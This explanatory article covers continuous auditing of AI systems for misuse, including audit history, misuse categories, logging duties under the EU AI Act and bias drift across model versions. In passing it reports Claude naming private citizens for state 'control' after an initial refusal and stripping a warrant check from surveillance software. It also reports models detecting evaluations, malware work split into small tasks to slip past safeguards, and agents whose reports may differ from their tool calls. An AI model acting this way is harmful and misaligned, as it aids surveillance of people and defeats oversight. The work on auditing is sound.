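# Continuous auditing of AI systems to detect misuse against people and society

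## What continuous auditing is and why single audits fall short

Continuous auditing means checking a system against stated criteria on an ongoing or near-real-time basis, rather than at long fixed intervals as in a conventional audit. Accountants developed the idea in the late 1980s for companies whose records had moved into large computer systems, and researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). The goal in auditing for misuse is to find harmful use of an AI system while someone can still stop it. Those responsible may be customers, organisations that use the system on other people, or the company that built it.

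### What makes a check an audit

An auditor compares evidence with criteria, reaches a verdict and is accountable for it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with pre-existing standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models and gives more attention to responsibility for the verdict. When several specialist firms share an audit, the paper calls for one lead auditor to be accountable for all of it, from the scope to the final report.

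The criteria matter as much as the evidence, as shown by the dispute over COMPAS, a program US criminal courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount how the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the program's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it had marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the program met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right about the data, so no verdict could settle the dispute without an agreed criterion.

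Before release, developers test a model in a controlled setting and use the results to predict how it will behave. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons why the prediction can fail: the same input can produce different outputs, real users do things that testers did not try, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Testers can establish that a model will help write a fraudulent message, but finding out whether anyone is using it to commit fraud requires evidence from after release.

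Monitoring is easily confused with auditing. Rao and colleagues use the word for any measurement of a system in operation. In a narrower sense, a monitor is a program or model that reads an AI system's activity and scores how suspicious it is. The score is evidence that somebody still has to judge against a criterion. The techniques used in monitoring and auditing may be nearly identical, but corporate auditors distinguish the two by who is responsible for them. *Continuous Auditing* (2015), a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, makes management responsible for continuous monitoring, while auditors run their own automated checks and test whether management's monitoring works.

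Finally, incident reporting starts only after someone notices a harm. A report from a user or journalist can prompt an audit, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong because people under covert surveillance, for example, don't know they have anything to report.

### From billing systems to AI

The technical idea first appeared in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989; 2018 reprint), in which the accounting researchers Groomer and Murthy proposed building audit modules into a company's application programs. These modules are sections of code that capture information of interest to an auditor while the program runs as usual. Vasarhelyi and Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991; 2018 reprint) described a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the firm's internal auditors. It took key measurements from large paperless systems,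 compared them with standards and alerted the auditor to problems.

The later *The CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes how this worked for telephone billing. The software read the day's management reports and extracted figures such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of severe data errors, and the total billed. It then checked whether the figures agreed with one another. For example, the dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus the value of those that failed a check, adjusted for any change in the amount held over. A deviation beyond a set threshold raised an alarm at one of four levels, from a minor fault in the audit software to a crisis for top management. The software ran tests every day that auditors would normally perform once a year, and the auditor stepped in only for exceptions.

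Two of Vasarhelyi's reservations about continuous auditing apply to AI. It probably costs more to start than a traditional audit, because someone must first write the auditors' knowledge into the software. Most organisations also probably lack the data and experience to set the alarm thresholds well. A billing department knows roughly how many invoices to expect each day, but nobody has a comparable figure for how many fraud attempts to expect on an AI service.

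The Institute of Internal Auditors advises that continuous auditing need not run in real time. It ties the frequency of checks to the level of risk, the business cycle and how much monitoring management already does. Its examples range from daily tests for duplicate payments to quarterly scans for missing software updates.

In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) connected this tradition to newer research on AI audits. They define continuous auditing of AI as a near-real-time electronic support system for auditors that automatically and continually audits an AI system for consistency with relevant norms and standards. They deliberately left out the word "principles" because a principle such as fairness has to be turned into a specific norm or standard before software can check it. The definition covers only the technical component, but they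 expect human auditors to work alongside it and take over the more interpretive tasks.

They then assessed 35 published tools and frameworks, giving each one point for every feature of continuous auditing that it met:

- collection of data
- automation
- criteria set in advance
- attention to legal requirements
- operation in real time
- regular repetition

Only seven scored five or six points. Ten scored three or four, and the remaining eighteen scored two or fewer. Regular repetition was the rarest feature, so most of what the field called AI auditing in 2022 produced snapshots. The scores reflect what the publications describe and do not measure how well any tool works in practice. Most of the higher-scoring tools dealt with fairness or general governance. The closest to misuse detection was a system that monitored information flows in cloud computing for malicious activity. Minkkinen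 and colleagues concluded that accounting frameworks could not simply fill the gap because they were organised around purchase orders and invoices.

They also raised a problem that does not arise when auditing a billing department. If AI is hard to trust because it is opaque and unpredictable, an automated auditor may have the same flaws and need its own auditor. They recommended keeping the auditing software simple and transparent.

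### Why a verdict ages

An audit's conclusions apply to the system the auditor examined, which may soon change or be replaced. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

The model itself may change. Many organisations rent a model from a provider, which can alter or retire it without asking them. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found that a model offered under the same name a year later showed a significantly different pattern of bias. The software around the model changes as well. A developer who lets an existing model browse the web or run code gives its users new ways to do harm, even if the model's parameters are the same ones the auditor tested. Loosening a safety filter can have the same effect.

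Even if developers froze all of this, users would still arrive with new purposes. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documented how a suspected state-sponsored group had AI carry out cyberattacks largely without human help. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described the same way of working among every class of attacker the company had investigated since, including lone individuals. An audit from autumn 2025 could have been entirely accurate and still have given no warning of this. Misuse differs from the ordinary drift of a statistical model because the people behind it respond to the checks. One espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

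Slow, thorough audits are still useful alongside continuous ones. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes. A company's governance and safety culture need a deep review only once or twice a year, a new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and patterns of user behaviour need constant automated monitoring. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) likewise keeps the annual audit as the professional baseline for high-risk areas and recommends continuous auditing where audit findings go out of date fastest. Continuous auditing requires investment in monitoring infrastructure, engineers to maintain it, and digital skills that internal audit teams often lack.

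### Who misuses AI, and who can see it

*User misuse* is harmful use by a person or group with an account on an AI service. Anthropic's report includes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud the people who signed up. The model's provider is best placed to see such a scheme because the operators' requests pass through its servers, while a victim sees only a convincing stranger. But the provider's view is limited. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's API key, the credential that lets its software call a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other targets. The requests therefore reached the provider through a victim's account. Anthropic also describes its published cases as the most notable, not as typical, so they cannot show how much misuse goes undetected.

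*Deployer misuse* is harmful use by an organisation that runs an AI system on other people, such as an employer, a platform or a government agency. It can begin as user misuse. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a consultant working for Mali's security services used Claude to help build a system that gathers records from the country's mobile phone companies and compiles them into files on individuals. Anthropic could observe the consultant's use of Claude while the system was being written. Once an agency runs such a system on its own machines, the agency holds the records, and the phone subscribers may never learn that the files exist. Where the results are visible, as they were with COMPAS, journalists and researchers can compare outcomes across many people and find a pattern that no single person could. Auditors get only modest help from the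 law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act addresses misuse by deployers only indirectly, chiefly through a duty to use high-risk systems according to their instructions.

*Developer misuse* is harmful use by the company that builds the model, or by insiders there. For example, a contractor might secretly alter an internal model for a foreign state. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats this as a risk to plan for and cites no actual case, but it notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders have the least visibility into this kind of misuse because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a company may run a dangerous system only internally, where tests of its public products cannot reach it. Detection then depends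 on the company's own logs and on colleagues who might notice something.

A recurring difficulty in continuous auditing is that whoever holds the best data may also be the party being audited. The provider and the auditor want roughly the same thing when a stranger abuses an AI service, but if the suspect is the deployer or developer, the suspect keeps the records. Minkkinen and colleagues expected continuous auditing to suit internal audit departments best because it needs constant access to the system, yet Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent.

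More frequent checks do not remove the conflict. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) considers a firm that reports figures about itself each round while an auditor chooses which rounds to examine. The firm can exploit the audit schedule, manipulate the evidence behind the figures, or take advantage of any leeway in how the auditor defined the measure. Earlier work on access for AI auditors mostly assumed that the audited firm would be honest.

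Facchini objects that continuous auditing, as Minkkinen and colleagues conceive it, presupposes an organisation that can change the system it checks. An employer that rents a model has its own hiring records, but it does not control the model or learn when the provider changes it. An auditor may therefore need evidence from both the employer and the provider to reach a verdict.

### The audit loop

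Continuous auditing runs as a loop of six steps, which the dating fraud can illustrate. Someone first writes the *criteria*, for instance that no customer may use the service to deceive people into sending money, precisely enough that two auditors would reach the same verdict. The provider keeps the *records* that auditors need to reach it, such as which account sent which requests and which version of the model answered. For *detection*, a monitor scores the activity and flags, say, a group of accounts that produce hundreds of affectionate messages under different names. In the *investigation*, a person checks whether the flagged records show fraud or something harmless, such as a novelist's drafts. If someone has broken the criterion, the provider takes *action*, which may mean closing the accounts, warning other companies or informing the police. In the *revision*, auditors and engineers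 use the false alarms and missed cases to correct the monitor, the records and, where the wording proved too loose, the criteria, and then the loop starts again.

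## Which harmful purposes audits should look for

An audit's criteria depend on which harmful purposes it should look for, and there is no agreed list of these. AI companies publish what they have caught customers doing, researchers who favour outside audits list the risks a company could be held accountable for, and lawmakers list the practices they want to ban. All these sources cover some misuse by individual users, but they differ widely on harm done by the organisations that build and deploy AI.

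### What providers have caught

Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas:

- cyber operations, such as breaking into networks to steal data
- influence operations, in which organised groups pose as ordinary members of the public
- surveillance of individuals or whole populations
- scams and fraud
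- biological misuse, meaning research that could help someone make a biological weapon
- development of conventional weapons, such as rockets and armed drones
- illicit distillation, in which a company covertly collects another model's answers in bulk to train its own

The space Anthropic gives each type of misuse is a poor guide to how much harm that misuse does. Cyber operations get 37 pages and scams and fraud get four, although the fake dating apps alone reached at least 25,000 people.

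Several of the surveillance cases concern people the Chinese state regards as politically troublesome. In one, Anthropic banned a cluster of accounts it linked to local police and state security bodies. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents. Claude refused another user's initial request but, after further prompting, provided guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which could mean a coercive summons or close monitoring of their movements. A state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

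Much of this work was summarising news and social media, which many companies and researchers also do. The purpose was clear from the instructions and the output. Users told Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the Chinese state and asked for daily reports in official templates. In a similar case, an automated system took in 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity and changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities". Some of its reports recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out. Even so, Anthropic had only medium confidence that a contractor was doing the work for government clients.

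The dating fraud was harder to recognise from the conversations. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human, and Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas on them over two weeks in April 2026. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to reassure suspicious customers on video calls. Once customers had used up a quota, they had to buy in-app coins to keep matching and messaging. The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, but its instructions otherwise read like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges.

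The clearer evidence was in the surrounding software, which included two components that an honest companion service would have little use for. One tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The other was active only while Apple or Google was reviewing the app.

Sometimes the people behind an operation state its purpose. Anthropic linked one influence campaign with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator gave Claude a standing file of instructions that described a coordinated operation "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, deliberately keeping the Emirates out of both speeches. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

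Other providers have found similar schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user whose tactics appeared to match online activity against dissidents and critics around the world. It also describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia.

### How auditors and lawmakers draw the list

Brundage and colleagues start from the company's responsibility. They want audits to cover harm that can be traced directly to something an AI company did or failed to do, and they sort it into four categories:

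- *Intentional misuse* takes in most of Anthropic's areas and adds violent crime, chemical and nuclear weapons, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.
- *Unintended system behaviour* covers harm that nobody wanted, as when a system permanently deletes critical files.
- *Information security* covers sabotage and the theft of models or user data.
- *Emergent social phenomena* are harms that arise between people and AI without clear misuse or malfunction, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

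They then compared the four categories with existing rules. Company policies and two US state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, fully cover only information security. The state laws don't cover emergent social phenomena at all. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers emergent social phenomena in part and the other three categories in full. An auditor who checks a company only against its own policy will therefore miss whatever the policy leaves out.

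Brundage and colleagues also tested their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is a weak test for misuse, because unnoticed harms, such as covert surveillance, may never enter the database.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act names specific practices and forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use AI systems for them. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, describes the targets as manipulation, exploitation, and social control or surveillance. The original bans have applied since February 2025. Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025), a compliance company's summary, lists eight:

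- manipulative or deceptive AI that causes significant harm
- exploitation of children, disabled people or people in social or economic difficulty
- social scoring that leads to disproportionate ill-treatment
- prediction of crime from a person's profile alone
- indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work or in education
- use of biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
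- real-time biometric identification in public places, which the Act restricts for police with some exceptions

Most of these are things that an employer, a school or a police force might do. Anthropic's report covers such organisations only where they, or someone working for them, used Claude.

Lawmakers added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One covers child sexual abuse material. The other covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* says this consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit.

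The new bans partly avoid the problem of proving intent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, they apply to systems designed to produce such material and to systems that lack reasonable safeguards where it is a foreseeable and reproducible output. An auditor can examine the safeguards and test whether the output recurs, without having to prove the maker's intent.

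The law still has gaps. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises lawmakers for rushing the new bans and points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An audit against Article 5 could therefore find nothing wrong with a European company whose product helps a foreign government monitor its citizens.

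### What provider lists tend to omit

*Discrimination* is missing from Anthropic's seven areas. Bias usually shows only across many job applications, and a provider may see each one separately. Brundage and colleagues do not include discrimination in their examples either, and they leave companies that only deploy AI to other kinds of audit. Article 5 bans a few forms of discrimination, such as using biometric data to sort people by race. It does not ban a hiring tool merely for rejecting more women than men, although other parts of the Act regulate hiring tools.

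Audits also tend to miss *manipulation by deployers*. Anthropic's influence cases involve customers who deceived the public through fake accounts. A gambling company could tune a chatbot to keep its most vulnerable customers betting without using fake accounts, and its requests might look like routine marketing. Article 5 of the EU AI Act could apply if the company exploited a vulnerability the article covers and caused significant harm.

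*Mass surveillance* appears in Anthropic's report, but mainly while a customer is building the system. The consultant in Mali designed his platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At his request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned his account, but the finished platform runs on local models, so the ban did not stop it.

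None of the lists includes *concentration of power*, meaning a small group's use of AI to escape the checks that courts, voters or its own staff would normally provide. Brundage and colleagues set aside what they call structural risks, such as economic transformation and the loss of human skills, though they do not oppose auditing them. Anthropic's surveillance cases suggest two ways AI could concentrate power. The Malian platform removed a legal check. In China, a religious affairs intelligence unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. A government that needs fewer analysts also has fewer people who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

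How a list describes a harm also affects who counts as its victim. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days from customers who believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. Anthropic, a competitor, classifies this as illicit distillation, which makes Anthropic the main victim. It was also developer misuse against Moonshot's customers, because some of their requests contained sensitive information that reached another company, probably without their knowledge.

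### Harm without a malicious user

A lonely person can become dependent on a chatbot that nobody set up to hurt them, so an auditor would have no hostile purpose to find. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose monitoring the model's behaviour instead, which companies can see from its logged replies. They argue that companies cannot measure psychological harm directly, because it may build up over many conversations and depends on circumstances in the user's life that the logs do not show.

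Researchers chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. Four are claims by a model that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a body or feels emotions. In the other four, the model urges users to stay for its own sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps the user spy on or expose someone else.

To train detectors, the researchers provoked these behaviours in several models and collected 47,062 replies. A language model labelled each reply for all eight behaviours, and only 2.7% of the labels were positive. A human annotator checked a sample of 644 replies and agreed with 92.4% of the labels.

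The best detector worked in two stages. A lightweight statistical classifier picked out likely cases, and a language model judged only those. In a test on replies labelled by the human annotator, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it found 76% of the real cases, averaged across the eight behaviours. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the first stage cut calls to the language model by 97.1%, which would make monitoring a large service much cheaper.

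The accuracy figures come from conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. With outside datasets, the researchers could check some flagged replies but could not estimate how many cases the detector missed. In one of those datasets, DelusionEval, which contains longer personal conversations, flags clustered in the same replies and in neighbouring ones far more often than chance would predict. A single affectionate reply may be harmless, so a cluster of flags gives an auditor a better reason to look closely.

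Detectors like these might also have flagged the dating personas, which posed as people. But they could equally flag an honest companion app, and the researchers excluded prompts that explicitly asked for role-play. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to know what the operator had told its customers.

### Why purpose is hard to observe

An auditor can read a request but usually has to infer its purpose. A security specialist hired to test a company's defences looks for the same weaknesses as a thief. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have made money both ways, by extorting two companies and by collecting rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from them through HackerOne, a platform that pays people for reporting security flaws.

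Biology poses the same problem. One group used Claude to draft a grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox virus, shut down an immune defence. The results could help someone weaken such a virus or make one more dangerous. Even the researchers on a project may not know its purpose. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive research. Anthropic argues that offenders who openly state their malice are often unsophisticated. If so, a monitor that searches for hostile statements will tend to miss the most capable offenders.

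Offenders can also divide their work into harmless-looking parts. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware and phishing pages. Its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the project into small web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions.

Evidence of purpose is therefore often spread across many sessions, or found in details of the account and the finished product. For advanced biology, Anthropic concludes that automated filters cannot reliably identify intent and that providers also need to verify who their users are and where they work. But affiliation can also be misleading. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

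Each sign in the table below is a reason to investigate, and none proves misuse by itself. The signs for concentration of power are the least certain because they are inferences from the surveillance cases.

| Purpose | Likely misuser | Observable signs | Main source of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | User | Many personas under one operator; instructions to deny being automated; tracking of suspicious customers | Honest role-play and companion services |
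| Cyberattack | User | Bulk handling of stolen passwords; malware rebuilt until security products miss it | Authorised security testing |
| Covert influence | User, sometimes working for a government | Batches of posts for many accounts; instructions to look spontaneous | Ordinary campaigning and marketing |
| Political surveillance | User while building the system, deployer while running it | Files on critics' weaknesses; scores for political sensitivity; disabled warrant checks | Journalism, academic research and lawful policing |
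| Biological or conventional weapons | User | Deliberately vague descriptions; work split across sessions; refused requests sent to another model | Medical research and civilian engineering |
| Illicit distillation | Rival developer | Thousands of linked accounts; repeated attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Authorised model training and evaluation |
| Sexual images without consent | User or deployer | Repeatable output showing identifiable people; missing safeguards | Whether the person consented |
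| Discrimination | Deployer | Different outcomes or error rates between groups | Disagreement over which measure of fairness applies |
| Manipulation | Deployer or developer | Appeals to stay for the chatbot's sake; targeting of vulnerable people | Ordinary persuasion and wanted companionship |
| Concentration of power | Developer or government | Removal of legal or human checks; undisclosed internal systems | Legitimate secrecy and central management |

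### How wide the list should be

The argument for a short list of catastrophic harms is that auditors can enforce it strictly. They can test a few dangers in depth, set a firm threshold and refuse to approve a company that misses it. A longer list includes harms whose definitions are disputed, as fairness was with COMPAS, and leaves auditors less time for each one. A company might then satisfy many easy requirements while the most serious danger got only a superficial check. Brundage and colleagues warn against audits becoming "a checkbox exercise".

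Anthropic's biology cases show that narrowly focused filters can work well against their target but miss other risks. The company's filters blocked high-risk work on dangerous viruses so reliably that a researcher studying avian influenza could use only its weakest models, which gave limited help. The filters did little to stop two other researchers, who were working on new venoms and toxins. That work fell outside the filters' purpose, which was to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

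A short list would also leave out the harms that most people are likely to face, such as a scam or an unfair rejection for a job. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed audit system could neglect the harms that most affect people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Covering an everyday harm therefore does not help if the audit examines too little of it.

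Article 5 suggests that a list can cover many subjects and still be strict if it defines each practice precisely. An auditor can check fairly directly whether an employer uses software to read its workers' emotions, but would find it much harder to establish whether a chatbot's manipulation has caused significant harm. The wording of each criterion may therefore matter more than the number of harms on the list.

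Auditors can also vary the type of inquiry. A report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) describes a range from specific questions to broad exploration that is informed by known risks but not limited to them. Specific questions suit well-defined practices, where an auditor can reach a firm verdict. Exploration suits harms such as manipulation and concentration of power, for which there are few agreed tests. It will rarely produce a clear pass or fail, but it can uncover harms that nobody had thought to list, and auditors can then write criteria for them.

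## The records an audit needs and how long a finding stays valid

An auditor can apply a criterion only if someone kept the relevant records when the events happened. Nobody can reliably recreate those records later, because the same input can produce a different output and the provider may have retired the model. So companies have to decide what to log before they know what will go wrong.

### Starting from the audit question

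*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early blueprint for making that decision. The paper defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence that answers concrete questions about an AI system. Some of this evidence is static, such as a document explaining a design choice, and the rest is dynamic, such as logs recorded while the system runs. The questions determine what to collect, and the paper advises against collecting everything available, partly to protect privacy.

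The blueprint grew out of two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits, such as the operator's name. Staff wanted to know whether each run had succeeded and how the software's confidence values changed over time. For this they needed version numbers, timestamps, the confidence values and a record of users' corrections. In the other, small health companies stored their users' data on a shared platform for research. Auditors asked whether the platform had checked for consent when it collected data, and which software libraries a given study had used. The answers were in different components, whose logs used different formats.

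Waltersdorfer and colleagues divided auditing into four steps. The auditor chooses the questions, sets up the collection of evidence from each component, lets software collect it while the system runs, and analyses and reports the results. Two projects are a narrow basis, and the team had built only part of the blueprint as a prototype. Neither project involved an operator with a motive to falsify the evidence, and such operators are a central problem in auditing for misuse.

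In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but most respondents had three years' experience or less in assessing robustness, and nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit. The paper covers robustness, meaning whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when conditions change, but its logging requirement also suits audits for misuse. Under that requirement, auditors should be able to reconstruct what a system received, what it produced, which version was running and what had changed.

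### What each record establishes

*Inputs and outputs* are the requests a model received and the replies it gave. An auditor needs whole conversations, in order. In the surveillance case where Claude first refused and later named ten private citizens, an auditor with only the first exchange would have seen a successful refusal. Auditors need the outputs to tell whether the model helped with what someone attempted, and the inputs to tell whether a user asked for a harmful reply or the model produced it unprompted.

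*Tool calls* are instructions that a model sends to other software, such as to search a database, run code or send an email. A log of these calls lets an auditor establish what an AI agent did, which may differ from what it reported doing. If the log omits them, an agent's statement that it sent 500 emails is weak evidence that it sent any.

The *model version* ties behaviour to a particular model. Facchini tested several companies' models for bias in 2025 and 2026, but in the first round did not log which model answered each request. The only evidence of which models were used was the old program code and the providers' bills. The bills for OpenAI's model were missing because the usage history no longer went back far enough.

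*System instructions* are the text an operator gives a model before the user's conversation begins. They help an auditor separate the operator's choices from the user's. In the dating fraud, the studio instructed the model never to admit to being automated. Without a record of that instruction, an auditor could have mistaken the personas' denials for a fault in the model.

*Safety settings* show which filters were active and how strict they were. If a harmful reply reached a user, the auditor needs to know whether a working filter missed it, which the company can fix, or an employee had switched the filter off, which the company has to explain.

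*Account identity* connects requests made in different sessions or from different accounts. Without it, a malware project that someone has split into small web-development tasks looks like unrelated harmless work. An account name alone can mislead, as when criminals used a stolen API key and their requests appeared under the victim's account. Login times and network addresses can help an auditor notice that someone else has taken over the account.

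*Alerts* show what the company's monitors detected and when. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend checking automated alerts before treating them as evidence of a problem. *Human decisions* show who reviewed an alert, what they concluded and what they did about it. If either record is missing, an auditor who finds months of fraud cannot tell whether the company failed to notice it or noticed and did nothing. The company has the most to gain from losing these records because they concern its own conduct more than its customers'.

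One organisation rarely holds all of this, especially if it rents its model. After practitioners pointed out this gap, Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement, which says that auditors should identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on and state how any lack of access limits their conclusion.

### What EU law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act will require some logging for high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools used in hiring and policing. *Article 12*, as published online by the European Commission, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

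Article 12 lists log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not have to include inputs that led to no match, so if a police officer searched for a journalist's face and found nothing, the log might not show whose face it was.

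Both providers and deployers must keep logs. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute gives the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). Six months is short for an investigation of misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered activity going back to the previous December, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the earliest evidence.

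These duties do not apply yet because lawmakers postponed them. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products that EU safety law already covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers all the high-risk rules, including the three articles.

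The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves the wording of the three articles unchanged. It lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can also order companies under its supervision to keep data, but this cannot recover logs that a company has already deleted or never made.

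### Making alterations visible

Owotogbe and colleagues want companies to protect logs from unauthorised alteration. One common method is a hash chain, which makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all earlier entries.

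A toy version needs only arithmetic. Each type of event has a code number, and the chain starts from zero. To get the next fingerprint, the system multiplies the previous one by 7, adds the new event's code, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose an employee later changes "reviewer dismisses alert" (code 30) to "reviewer escalates alert" (code 31) to make the company look more diligent.

| Log entry | Code | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
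|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises alert | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reviewer dismisses alert | 30, changed to 31 | 17 | 18 |
| Account stays open | 5 | 27 | 34 |

If the auditor received the final fingerprint, 27, on the day of the events, the auditor can tell from the new value, 34, that someone has altered the log. With this toy function, a forger could easily adjust another entry to get back to 27. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

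The auditor must hold a fingerprint that the company cannot change. Otherwise the company could rewrite the log and recalculate the whole chain. A hash chain also doesn't reveal entries that were false when they were written, or events that were never logged. If an insider switches off logging before misusing a model, the chain stays intact but the misuse is missing from it. Auditors can look for missing entries by comparing the log with independent records, such as bills or other companies' logs.

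### How a finding expired within a year

Even a complete and accurate log describes a system only at a particular time. Facchini tested how long an audit finding stays valid by having language models act as venture capital investors. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same, but the founders' universities varied, as did the gender and origin their names signalled. Half the profiles named an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) and half a less prestigious one in the same country.

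Facchini submitted each of 216 profiles 25 times, so each run took 5,400 requests. The runs in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 totaled 248,400 requests. The first round covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The later rounds added successors to those models and a model from Anthropic.

By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired the original models, and the hosting company that Facchini used had stopped offering DeepSeek's through the same form of access. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, and its pattern of bias had changed. Facchini measured bias as the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to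 0.37, and its preference for French over White American founders had fallen from 0.30 to zero.

The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so they could not have caused the change. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite preference was almost the same, at 0.38. A joint test of nine such effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. The evidence for a general shift is therefore stronger than the evidence for a change in any particular effect. Facchini could not determine whether OpenAI had replaced the model or changed how it was served.

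The successors differed from the original models in all four pairs. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its new model funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the elite advantage in the amount received shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day, so the other three comparisons mix the effect of a new model with that of a year's delay.

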